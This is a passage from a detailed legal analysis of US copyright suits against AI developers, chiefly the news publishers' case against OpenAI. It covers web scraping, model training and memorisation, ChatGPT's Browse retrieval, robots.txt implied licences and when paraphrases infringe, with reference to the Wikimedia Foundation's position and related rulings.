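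The most promising argument starts from the fair use section itself, which refers to use "by reproduction in copies". This could mean that reproduction is a means and the use is whatever the copier is trying to achieve. A court would then have no purpose to assess until somebody did something with the scraped page. Older cases fit this reading fairly well. Courts have allowed software companies to copy a rival's program to study it, and allowed Google to scan books to make them searchable, without asking whether the first copy was worth making for its own sake.

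In those cases, though, the courts held that the copying was fair use, not that it was no use at all. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), one of the software cases, the Ninth Circuit said that an intermediate copy could infringe even if the finished product did not, before holding that Accolade's copying was fair use. The statute's wording can also support the publishers, since "use by reproduction" may mean that reproducing a work is one way of using it.

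The Foundation's claim is therefore persuasive if it means that a copy should be judged by its purpose, but much less so if it means that copying needs no justification. The two readings would often produce the same result, but they differ over who has to prove what. Fair use is a defence that OpenAI must establish, whereas if scraping is not a use, the plaintiffs have no claim until OpenAI does something more. The readings also differ when a company copies millions of works and keeps them in case they prove useful one day. The second reading would allow this, but Alsup thought it was unlawful when the works were pirated, and the Texaco decision, which binds Stein, counts against archival copying even by a company that does research.

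### Open pages, paywalls and pirated books

The Foundation's argument is about web pages, but if copying is not a use, it is hard to see why the source of the copy should matter. LibGen is also a website, so a court would need some further reason to keep the argument from covering pirated books. Sag's focus on market harm provides one, and it suits open web pages well because crawling a free article doesn't replace a purchase.

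Paywalled articles are harder to classify. According to PPC Land, journalists reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl's archive contains many of them because its scraper never runs the code that checks for a subscription. In these cases, the publisher's server sends the full text and relies on the visitor's browser to hide it. The publisher can point to a lost sale because it was charging for the article, but the scraper did not have to break into anything to get the text.

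In December 2025 Stein dismissed a claim that OpenAI had circumvented technical protections on Ziff Davis's sites, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). He found that Ziff Davis had not shown that instructions telling bots not to scrape were a protection of the kind the law covers. The ruling concerned a separate statute on circumvention, so it did not decide whether the copying infringed copyright. A site that withholds an article until the reader logs in would have a better circumvention claim than one that only posts such instructions.

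The Times corpus raises a different problem, because OpenAI got it from a legitimate distributor but under terms that limited it to non-commercial use. If copying is not a use and training is fair, that condition has no force in copyright law, and the publisher may have only a claim for breach of contract. The Foundation accepts the same result for Wikipedia's licence.

The scraping claim also limits what the Foundation can argue about retrieval. When ChatGPT looks up a page to answer a question, it first copies the page. If copying alone is not a use, the Foundation can't object to that step and has to base its case on what the chatbot does with the text afterwards. On the publishers' theory, the copying itself can infringe, so they would still have a claim when an answer repeats little of the page's wording, whereas the Foundation might not.

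## Training a model on copied pages

After OpenAI has copied a page, it can train a model on the text. Whether this is fair use depends partly on what training does with the text and how much of it the model keeps.

### From a page to a model

The raw file of a Wikipedia article on a hurricane, for example, is full of computer code, so software first extracts the readable text. According to OpenAI, its scripts look for the main block of language and may leave out bylines and similar details. The news plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deliberately removed copyright notices at this step.

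The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The hurricane made landfall in", it might give "Florida" a probability of 10%. If the article says "Florida", the training program scores the model's error as the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3. At a probability of 90%, the error would be about 0.1. The program works out how much each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, contributed to the error, and adjusts them slightly so that "Florida" becomes more likely in that position. It repeats this for each token on the page and on the other pages in the training set. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens.

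The finished model consists of weights and has no file containing the hurricane article. From most pages it keeps general patterns, such as how English sentences work or which words tend to appear near "storm surge". But it can memorise text. If a passage appears many times in the training data, the small adjustments add up until the model predicts each word almost with certainty and can reproduce the passage.

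Wikipedia is a good candidate for this because many other sites copy its articles. OpenAI also gave it extra weight when training GPT-3. According to the paper describing the model, training went through the Wikipedia text about 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the much larger Common Crawl collection.

Sag cites a study by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. It found that one version of Meta's Llama model had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but not most of the other books tested. A model that can recite a novel is arguably a copy of it, so a company that lets people download the model may also be distributing the novel. The study suggests that courts may have to decide work by work whether a model is a copy.

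### Why the Foundation accepts training

Press accounts report the Foundation's conclusion that training is likely fair use, but they give few of its legal reasons. The reasons it has given in public are mostly about the consequences of a narrow rule.

Its different answers on training and retrieval do suggest a legal reason. Training uses a page's text inside the company, while a chatbot that retrieves the page may show the text to a reader. Sag makes a similar argument in detail, saying that technical copying does not replace the original if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience, and that such copying is fair use unless it significantly harms the market. He and other scholars have argued for this principle, which they call non-expressive use, for more than a decade. He finds it in cases about a plagiarism detector and a searchable library of scanned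 books, and above all in Authors Guild v. Google.

### What the Google decision allows

Google scanned more than 20 million library books without asking their authors. Anyone could search the full text, but for books in copyright Google showed only snippets, each about an eighth of a page long. It showed no more than three per search and permanently blocked parts of every book so that users could not piece together the whole text through repeated searches. In 2015, the Second Circuit held that both the scanning and the snippets were fair use. The court found Google's purpose highly transformative because the search gave people information about books and did not replace reading them.

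OpenAI's case for training is similar, since the company designed its models not to display the articles they trained on. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative.

The Copyright Alliance replies that the Google case is distinguishable. Google's search produced no new text, and it directed readers to books they could buy or borrow. A language model generates new text, some of it on the same subjects and for the same readers as the articles it was trained on. The news plaintiffs argue that training is not transformative because OpenAI's models can generate news content. OpenAI answers that making the facts in a news story easier to find counts in favour of fair use.

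The Alliance also relies on the Supreme Court's Warhol decision, which concerned a magazine's use of Warhol's picture of Prince to illustrate a story about the musician. Warhol had based the picture on a photograph that could have served the same purpose, and the new meaning he gave it was not enough to make the use transformative. Under the decision, a defendant whose commercial use shares the original's purpose needs some other justification for copying.

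This makes it harder for OpenAI to win by arguing only that a language model is new and useful. But the disputed use in Warhol was a published picture that competed with the photographer's own licences, whereas Google's scans, like OpenAI's training copies, stayed out of public view. The Second Circuit also still relies on its older reasoning. OpenAI's argument about serving the public without giving it access to the copies comes from Romanova v. Amilus (2025), a Second Circuit case about a photograph. The Google decision therefore still binds Stein, and Warhol has probably weakened it less than the Alliance suggests. It is harder to say whether that decision, which concerned a search tool, extends to a model that generates text.

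Sag would answer that by looking at what the model produces for ordinary users under realistic conditions. He rejects as vague the argument that a model "absorbs" the expressive value of its training text even when it repeats none of the wording. Copyright doesn't protect style, so a novelist who objects that a model learned the way she writes from her book would still need to point to some of her own expression in the output.

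The second and third fair use factors are less contested for news articles. OpenAI cites a copyright treatise which says that newspapers "typically contain little expression" and that others should be free to borrow from them liberally. Most Wikipedia articles are also factual, which supports the Foundation's view for its own pages. The third factor, the amount taken, seems to weigh against OpenAI because it may have trained on whole articles, but Alsup and Chhabria both thought it reasonable to copy entire books for training.

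### How often ChatGPT repeats an article

Both sides' experts have measured this. OpenAI's motion reports their results as follows.

| Who ran the test | What they tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | A sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions, or 0.00012% |
| The news plaintiffs' experts | Several analyses of their own | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
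| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works, with more than 68,000 answers | No reproductions |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 works | On average, 2.3% of a work's content |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, some to models the public cannot use | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of those plaintiffs' works, with less than 4.4% of each on average |

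The first two rows are OpenAI's best evidence, because both sides' experts found similarly low rates, close to zero. OpenAI says the longest passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. Evidently, people either don't use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles or rarely succeed when they try.

A low rate can still produce a fair number of copies. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. At its expert's rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim reproductions. These would probably do little damage to the market for the Times, but any one of them could infringe if the passage were long enough.

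The conversation figures are also a poor measure of how much the models have memorised. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted articles, so a low rate is partly a result of these safeguards. The experiments in the last two rows come closer to measuring memorisation, but OpenAI objects that no ordinary user would go to that much effort. Even so, the publishers say the case covers 10.8 million articles, so a share just under 2.6% could mean that the experts extracted parts of more than 100,000 articles.

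OpenAI compares the 4.4% average with the Google case, where the plaintiffs' researchers recovered up to 16% of a book. The comparison favors OpenAI because 4.4% is an average, while 16% was the most that anyone recovered, in scattered fragments and after weeks of work. The experts could have extracted much longer passages from some articles and still averaged 4.4%. However, 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is only 44 words.

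The news plaintiffs continue to allege that ChatGPT repeats their articles verbatim or summarises them closely. When the Times sued in 2023, it attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 continued the paper's articles at length, often almost word for word. The examples are good evidence that the model had memorised some articles, but weaker evidence of what readers actually get, because the Times got them by giving the model the opening of each article.

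Stein ruled in 2025 that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas, which helps OpenAI defend close summaries of newspaper articles. But later that year he refused to dismiss the novelists' claim over ChatGPT's outputs, pointing to a detailed summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. A novelist invents the plot, so a summary can take protected expression from a novel more easily than from a news report.

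### Lost readers and licence fees

OpenAI's most effective point about the fourth factor, market harm, in the news cases is the age of the articles. Of its works in the case, the Times published more than 95% before OpenAI existed and two-thirds before 1981. A model that has learned about the 1951 baseball season is unlikely to draw many subscribers away from the paper, and the Times passed its target of 12 million subscribers in 2025. The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT substitutes for news because it satisfies people's demand for information. OpenAI replies that the Second Circuit already rejected this argument in the Google case.

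The publishers' argument about licensing is stronger. Companies now pay for text to train on, and if OpenAI can take it without paying, publishers lose the fee. The Copyright Alliance says "robust" markets for such licences exist. Its examples include OpenAI's own deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, and a deal between the Times and Amazon.

The argument about lost licence fees can be circular. A publisher has lost a fee only if OpenAI had to pay one, and OpenAI did not have to pay if training is fair use. The Second Circuit has tried to limit this problem. In the Texaco case, it counted lost licence fees only in "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". In Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006), which concerned concert posters reproduced in a book about the Grateful Dead, it held that copyright owners cannot claim lost fees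 from a transformative market. The Alliance relies on Texaco, and Sag relies on Bill Graham. The licensing dispute therefore depends on the first factor, and a finding that training is highly transformative would probably settle it.

Sag adds that many existing deals don't prove there is a market for training rights, because a company may be paying for access to a private archive or to avoid a lawsuit. He also thinks licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. This argument is strong for millions of blogs and forum posts but weaker for the Times, which has one owner and a legal department. If a court accepted it for the whole web, OpenAI would be excused from paying even the publishers it could most easily find.

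### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train Llama. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use so transformative that the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of that harm.

The authors had argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their books and that they had lost licence fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because experts could not get the model to produce more than about 50 words of any of their books, and the second because it was circular. He thought they had neglected a much stronger argument, now known as market dilution. If a company trains a model on novels, the model's users can then produce new novels almost instantly. Together, these may crowd human authors out of the market, even if none copies a sentence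 from an existing book. Under the fair use statute, courts consider the effect of a use on the market for the original, and the statute does not require the harm to come from copied wording.

Chhabria expected the dilution argument to succeed in many future cases, so his decision supports training less than the result suggests. He said the decision did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that these authors had made the wrong arguments. The US Copyright Office had accepted the dilution argument in a report a month earlier. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that the report said some training uses may be fair and others not.

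The main objection is that copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. In the Anthropic case, Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competing books to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well". Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren is different because a model could help one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

Sag objects that an individual author's rights are a poor fit for a collective harm. If OpenAI removed one novelist's books from its training data, its models would still produce roughly as many thrillers, so it is hard to say that copying her books caused the flood. He accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in some circumstances. His objection is persuasive when an author sues alone, but the authors suing OpenAI are suing as a class. If each author's effect is judged separately,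 a company could copy all of them and owe nothing, because no single book made the difference.

No appeals court has settled the matter, and Law360's *IP Notebook* still described dilution as an unsettled theory in late September. The theory is likely to help the novelists more than the newspapers, because a model trained on thrillers can write another thriller, but a model trained on old newspapers cannot report today's news without looking it up.

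Of the theories in this case, dilution comes closest to describing Wikipedia's loss of readers to trained models. The Times reporter Tiffany Hsu wrote in July 2026, in a passage quoted by Copyhype, that "Wikipedia is being exploited to train its own competitors". But Wikipedia gives its articles away, so a court might find no market to dilute. The Foundation has also largely given up the argument by accepting that training is likely fair use.

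### What other courts have done since

The most important ruling since Kadrey went against an AI developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built an AI tool for searching court decisions and trained it on memos based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for the company's legal research service, Westlaw. According to the law firm FKKS, the trial judge found in 2025 that some of the memos looked more like the headnotes than like the underlying court opinions, and he ruled for Thomson Reuters.

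On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed that ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a highly similar purpose.

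This was the first time a federal appeals court had decided whether AI training was fair use. The Copyright Alliance's Madigan (2026) states his conclusion in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The group also says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, saying that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

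The decision does not bind Stein, and OpenAI can distinguish it. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's AI did not generate text and that it competed with Westlaw more directly than the chatbots compete with their plaintiffs. But the decision should still trouble the Foundation, because Ross lost even though its tool gave users court opinions, not headnotes, and never showed the public what it had copied. Hiding the copied text will not always protect a developer that trains on a rival's work. A company that trained a model on Wikipedia in order to publish a competing encyclopedia would have a weaker defence than OpenAI, and the Foundation allows for that result by writing "likely".

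The licensing argument also remains open in the Ross litigation. The trial judge counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, and Thomson Reuters repeated the point on appeal, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of harm. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing Concord v. Anthropic in California, refused to find that Anthropic was irreparably harming music publishers' licensing market, because whether training was fair use "remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025).

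Lee now has to decide that question herself. Universal, Concord and ABKCO want her to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in its outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says that training was fair use, that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, and that it had no particular need for these lyrics. In PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers argue that this last claim counts against fair use, because Anthropic had no justification for taking songs it did not need.

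This is a clever use of Warhol, and publishers could try it against OpenAI, which also says it wanted a broad mixture of text and did not target news. The weakness is that no single work is necessary to a training set of billions of pages, so the argument would count against nearly all training at that scale. It also weakens the publishers' claim to lost fees, because few companies would pay much for lyrics they could do without.

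At a hearing on October 21, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that AI "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. She does not appear to have ruled yet. Her decision could test the Foundation's approach, because the publishers offer Claude's lyric outputs as evidence of why Anthropic copied the songs. If she agrees with them, a chatbot's outputs would count against its training as well, and Stein would have a reason to judge the two less separately than the Foundation wants.

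Another California judge, Charles Breyer, will hear arguments by video on December 18 in the Mosaic case, in which authors are suing Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over Books3, a collection of pirated books. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that the court moved the hearing from October 30. MosaicML released models that anyone can download and run, so the case is closer than OpenAI's to the open-source development that the Foundation wants to protect. But the defendants lack one of OpenAI's strongest points, which is that OpenAI can filter what ChatGPT tells its users, because a developer has little control over a model once other people run it on their own computers.

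## Fetching pages to answer a question

PPC Land reports that OpenAI's motion shows how Browse works by reproducing an exchange from September 26, 2024, in which a ChatGPT user asked when Hurricane Helene was expected to make landfall. Suppose someone now asks how much damage Helene did in North Carolina, and ChatGPT takes part of its answer from Wikipedia's article on the storm.

### From the question to the answer

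ChatGPT first rewrites the question as a search query and adds details the user left out. In OpenAI's museum example, "when does MoMA open today" becomes "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". The query goes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which returns links and short snippets. Bing can respond quickly because its crawler has already copied the pages into an index. ChatGPT uses the snippets to choose pages that may be relevant, and only then requests the article from Wikipedia's servers.

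An article on a hurricane covers much more than the damage in one state, so the software picks out an excerpt relevant to the question. It puts the excerpt into the prompt, the text the model works from, along with the question and excerpts from other sites. The model then writes its answer token by token, as it would without retrieval, but it can also draw on some of the article's wording. ChatGPT shows the user the answer and links to its sources, but not the excerpts.

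Along the way, these steps can produce five copies of all or part of the article.

| Copy | Who makes it | How long it lasts | Nearest equivalent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article in Bing's index | Microsoft, before anyone asks | Until Bing updates or drops the page | Common Crawl's archive |
| A snippet in the search results | Microsoft sends it and OpenAI receives it | At least until ChatGPT has chosen which pages to open | None |
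| The fetched article | OpenAI | At least until the software has picked an excerpt | The page in a training set, which can last for years |
| The excerpt in the prompt | OpenAI | At least until the model finishes its answer | The tokens that the model trains on |
| Any of the article's wording in the answer | OpenAI, or on some AI companies' view the user | As long as the user or OpenAI keeps the conversation | None, unless the model later repeats a memorised passage |

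The times in the middle rows are minimums. A company can store a fetched page in case another user needs it, and a follow-up question may send the excerpt back to the model with the rest of the conversation. OpenAI also keeps conversations, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised ones as evidence in this case. Since 2024 OpenAI has had its own crawler for Browse, OAI-SearchBot, so Bing's index may not be the only one Browse uses.

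Retrieval gives the model the page's exact words while it writes, without changing the model's weights as training does. The model can therefore repeat a fetched passage much more easily than one from its training data, and whether ChatGPT does so depends largely on the limits OpenAI sets. OpenAI says the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer.

The two processes also select pages differently. No single page matters much to training, but ChatGPT fetched the Helene article because it seemed likely to answer the user's question.

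### Why the Foundation treats retrieval differently

Rijo reports that the Foundation objects to retrieval because it comes between authors and their readers. According to Folha de S.Paulo, the Foundation also complains that services like ChatGPT reproduce Creative Commons text without necessarily meeting the licence's terms.

The first fair use factor concerns the purpose of the use. People open Wikipedia's article to find out what Helene did, and ChatGPT fetches it to tell them the same thing. After the Warhol decision, a commercial copier with a purpose so close to the original's needs a good justification. The fourth factor concerns whether the use replaces the original. A user who gets the damage figure from ChatGPT has less reason to visit Wikipedia, and some research has found that AI summaries reduce visits.

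The Foundation's remaining complaint, that retrieval separates readers from authors, is harder to fit into copyright law. The fourth factor covers a work's "potential market" and its "value". Wikipedia charges readers nothing, so the Foundation would have to persuade Stein that credit and future volunteers are part of an article's value. Commercial publishers can argue market harm more easily. According to the complaint that Stein summarises in *Opinion & Order* (2025), Ziff Davis rarely uses paywalls and earns money from advertising, licensing and commissions on products that readers buy through links in its reviews. Losing visits can therefore reduce its revenue.

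The most useful precedent for the Foundation is Fox News v. TVEyes (2018), which the Copyright Alliance also cites against OpenAI. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock. Its customers, mostly businesses and other organisations, could search the recordings for a word and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit considered the service somewhat transformative because it let people find a few relevant minutes among many hours of television. But the court ruled for Fox because TVEyes gave customers nearly everything they might want from a Fox broadcast and deprived Fox of licence fees it could have earned.

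The case supports the Foundation's conclusion and its method of treating each use separately. Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal, so the court could rule against the clips without ruling against the index used to find them. The judges also gave little weight to the factual nature of news because a broadcaster's report contains more than facts.

But TVEyes customers watched Fox's own footage, whereas ChatGPT usually writes a new text. The defendant in Associated Press v. Meltwater (2013) also supplied original material. Meltwater scraped news sites and sent its customers excerpts that matched their search terms, typically including the opening of the article. Another judge of Stein's court rejected its claim to be a kind of search engine, partly because customers rarely clicked through to the articles. Both decisions are strong authority against a chatbot that displays long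 passages, but much weaker authority against one that states a damage figure in its own words.

The Times has asked Stein to rely on Supreme Court and Second Circuit decisions rather than recent rulings by other trial judges, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). That approach would give TVEyes more weight than Meltwater, but it would also give more weight to Authors Guild v. Google, OpenAI's best case. Federal agencies' views don't bind Stein, and the Copyright Office released its May 2025 report on generative AI only in a prepublication version, as Lowenstein notes.

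The news plaintiffs have their own evidence about lost readers. They say that Microsoft recorded lower click-through rates to the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis sites from Copilot, its chatbot, than from ordinary Bing search. They also quote Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that the advantage of chatbots is that they answer a question instead of returning links to look through. And they cite the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who said that in June 2025 OpenAI scraped 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google.

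Cloudflare's ratio is weak evidence about retrieval, because a company that crawls heavily for training will have a high ratio even if its chatbot sends many readers to the sites it quotes. The Copilot comparison is better evidence because it looks at what users do after they get an answer. However, the figures are redacted in the public version of the publishers' brief, and Copilot is Microsoft's product, not OpenAI's.

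Much of the evidence on lost readers is under seal, so an outsider like the Foundation has little basis for saying that neither side has explored the subject deeply.

### OpenAI's defence of Browse

OpenAI describes Browse as an "interactive research tool" that mirrors how a person looks something up. It argues that journalists report the news to engage readers, while Browse finds public pages, extracts facts from them and writes an original answer with citations. OpenAI also says the law favours copying that stays inside a company and takes only what copyright doesn't protect.

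The claim about internal copying has good support in the case law, but the claimed difference in purpose is less convincing, because people also read newspapers and encyclopedias to find things out, and Wikipedia could fairly be called a "research tool" too. OpenAI could argue more persuasively that Browse combines sources. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has ChatGPT read fifty sources on hurricanes and gets back a synthesis, which no single article provides. The case for a new purpose is stronger when the answer depends less on any one page, so it would be weak for an answer about Hurricane Helene that relies on Wikipedia alone.

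On the nature of the works, OpenAI repeats the argument it made about training, that the articles are published and factual. On the amount taken, it says that Browse uses only excerpts, doesn't display them and limits how much of each source can appear in an answer. It follows the Google decision in asking Stein to look at what reaches the public.

OpenAI says it received only a snippet from Bing, and never requested the page, in more than 96% of the instances in which the news plaintiffs say Browse made an infringing copy. If that is right, most of the alleged copies are a sentence or two that ChatGPT used to decide where to look. The figure is little help in judging the remaining instances, which include the answers most likely to draw heavily on an article.

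OpenAI's argument on market harm relies almost entirely on the Google decision, which did not count sales lost because a snippet had supplied a fact. OpenAI reasons that a publisher likewise can't complain if ChatGPT satisfies a reader with facts from the publisher's article. It says this would hold even if every AI company did the same.

The legal principle is sound, but Google chose snippets that would usually leave a reader needing the book, while OpenAI designed Browse to give the user an answer. As a result, more readers never visit the source. Losing those readers isn't by itself a copyright harm, because the court still has to ask whether Browse replaced their visits by giving them the facts or by giving them the author's way of presenting those facts.

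Publishers can also point to a licensing market. Under OpenAI's deal with Axel Springer, ChatGPT gives users summaries of the publisher's articles with credit and links, much as Browse does with other publishers' pages. In TVEyes, lost licence fees helped Fox win. But, as with training deals, OpenAI may have been paying for something else, such as access to paywalled articles.

If copyright law doesn't cover their loss, publishers have few other claims. OpenAI cites International News Service v. Associated Press (1918) for the rule that nobody owns the news. The Associated Press won that case on the theory that a rival had unfairly appropriated its fresh reporting, but later decisions have greatly narrowed that theory. In December 2025 Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by using its articles in training, because federal copyright law displaces such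 claims.

### Robots.txt and the implied licence

As a fallback, OpenAI argues that the publishers allowed Browse to copy their pages by not stopping it. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its software would request pages for users under the name ChatGPT-User and would obey robots.txt. A site could refuse these requests with two lines in that file, one naming ChatGPT-User and the other disallowing the whole site. OpenAI also published the internet addresses its bots used, so that a site could block them even if they ignored robots.txt.

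Times employees discussed the announcement nine days after OpenAI made it. The newspaper took nearly a year to refuse ChatGPT-User, and it blocked the software on its servers in April 2024. The Intercept refused ChatGPT-User in January 2024. OpenAI says the other publishers also knew, or had reason to know, about its bots. It argues that search engines have crawled the web for decades on the understanding that owners who object will opt out. It also points out that the news plaintiffs use scrapers themselves.

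This defence would cover only copies that Browse made before each publisher blocked it. Its closest precedent is Field v. Google (2006), from a federal court in Nevada. Blake Field put his writing online knowing that Google would store and display copies. He also knew which instruction would prevent this, but chose not to use it and then sued. The judge found both an implied licence and fair use.

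The Times did not set this kind of trap. OpenAI's other authorities have weaknesses too. In De Forest Radio v. United States (1927), a patent case, the Supreme Court found a licence based on more than the owner's silence: the owner had told the government it would not interfere and had supplied drawings to speed up the work. In Parker v. Yahoo! (2008), a Pennsylvania judge accepted an implied licence for search engines' stored copies but let the owner pursue a claim over copies the search engines kept showing after he sued. The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, months before it fully blocked Browse, and suing is a fairly clear way to withdraw consent.

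Meltwater is the most direct authority against OpenAI. The judge refused to infer a licence from the absence of a robots.txt instruction, because doing so would make copyright owners responsible for preventing infringement. OpenAI replies that Meltwater offered no expert evidence on robots.txt, so the judge wrongly assumed that the file could only admit or refuse all crawlers for all purposes. OpenAI uses the name GPTBot when collecting training data and ChatGPT-User when fetching pages for users, so a publisher can refuse one and admit the other.

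This is a fair distinction, but it does not answer the judge's main objection, which is about who has to act. Refusing ChatGPT-User also would not have prevented most of the disputed copies if, as OpenAI's figures indicate, over 96% of them are snippets from Bing, because Microsoft's crawler collects the pages behind those snippets. The publisher would have had to instruct Bing as well, and might have lost its place in Bing's search results.

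When Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's circumvention claim, he held that a robots.txt file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. The comparison helps OpenAI less now, because the absence of a sign doesn't invite anyone onto the lawn. OpenAI can reply that a sign still shows what the owner wants, and that publishers who regularly use such signs imply permission when they leave one out. Research from the Reuters Institute, which OpenAI cites, found that 48% of the most widely used news sites across ten countries were blocking its crawlers by the end of 2023. This shows that publishers knew how to refuse, but also that nearly half of them had objected within months, which makes it harder to infer consent from the industry's customs.

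The implied-licence argument fits Wikipedia badly because Wikipedia's pages carry an express licence that sets out what copiers may do and on what conditions. A court has little reason to imply a different licence with no conditions. Blocking would also be a poor remedy for the Foundation, which wants ChatGPT's users to find Wikipedia, because blocking ChatGPT-User may remove links to the site as well as stop the copying.

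### When a paraphrase infringes

Suppose the Helene article gives a state estimate of $60 billion in damage. ChatGPT can repeat that number and link to the page without infringing copyright, because the estimate is a fact. If it copies three paragraphs word for word, it reproduces protected expression and must rely on fair use or a licence. Most of the difficult cases are answers that closely paraphrase the article.

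OpenAI relies on Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline (1999) for the principle that anyone may restate facts from the news, but the newspaper won that case. Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese news articles. The Second Circuit held that most of the disputed abstracts infringed because they followed the articles' structure and presented the same facts in much the same order. Abstracts that took only the facts did not infringe. The court also rejected Comline's fair use defense.

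Under the decision, which binds Stein, changing the words is not always enough to avoid infringement. An answer that takes its damage figure from Wikipedia and its death toll from a newspaper should be safe. But a 400-word answer may infringe if it follows the article's section on North Carolina in order and keeps the editors' choice of what to include. Writers describing a single hurricane have some freedom in how to tell its story, but less than a novelist has, because events largely dictate the order.

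Stein's own rulings are broadly consistent with this. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the ChatGPT news summaries that he found not substantially similar to the originals in April 2025 also differed from them in style, tone, length and sentence structure. In the 2025 opinion of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, Stein held that word-for-word excerpts in ChatGPT's answers were too incomplete to count as copies under a statute on copyright notices, but he noted that reproducing part of an article might still create liability on other grounds. Reproducing only part of an article therefore does not by itself rule out ordinary infringement.

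Stein took a stricter view when he let the novelists' claim go ahead in October 2025. He applied the "more discerning observer" test, in which a court sets aside the unprotected parts of a work and compares the rest. Under that test, ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* could be too similar to the novel because it repeated the plot, characters and themes. Its outline for a sequel could also be too similar. MLex's *OpenAI must face US copyright claims over ChatGPT, judge rules* (2025) reports that Stein regarded the summaries as attempts to condense central protected elements, even though they did not include every plot twist. Stein expressly left fair use undecided.

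The October ruling creates a problem for the Foundation because Wikipedia has thousands of plot summaries that volunteers wrote without novelists' permission. Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, calls the decision an assault on the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction. He teaches a 2017 case from the same district in which condensed children's versions of classic novels infringed, and each year he asks his students why a Wikipedia plot summary probably would not. He now thinks he may have to reconsider. If the summaries would infringe without a fair use defense, Wikipedia would also have to depend on fair use, where its educational and non-commercial purpose would help it more than OpenAI's purpose helps OpenAI.

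The problem also arises with nonfiction. A volunteer who writes about Helene restates facts from newspaper reports in new words and links to them in footnotes. Some readers then never open the reports. Browse does something similar in seconds. A rule that treated every useful summary as a substitute for its source would therefore threaten Wikipedia too.

The Foundation can avoid this by objecting only to answers that reproduce a page, which is how Rijo and Folha describe its position. It could also argue that Wikipedia is factually different, since volunteers build a lasting article that others can check and correct, while a chatbot writes a new private answer for each user. But if ChatGPT usually gives users the facts in its own words, as OpenAI says, an objection limited to reproduction would not cover most of Browse's answers, and Wikipedia could lose readers to them without OpenAI owing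 it anything under copyright law.

### The copy in the prompt

An answer that gives only the damage figure can still depend on a copy of the article's wording, because the software had to put an excerpt into the prompt. Whether that copy infringes by itself matters most to the news plaintiffs, who count grounding and the output as separate acts of copying.

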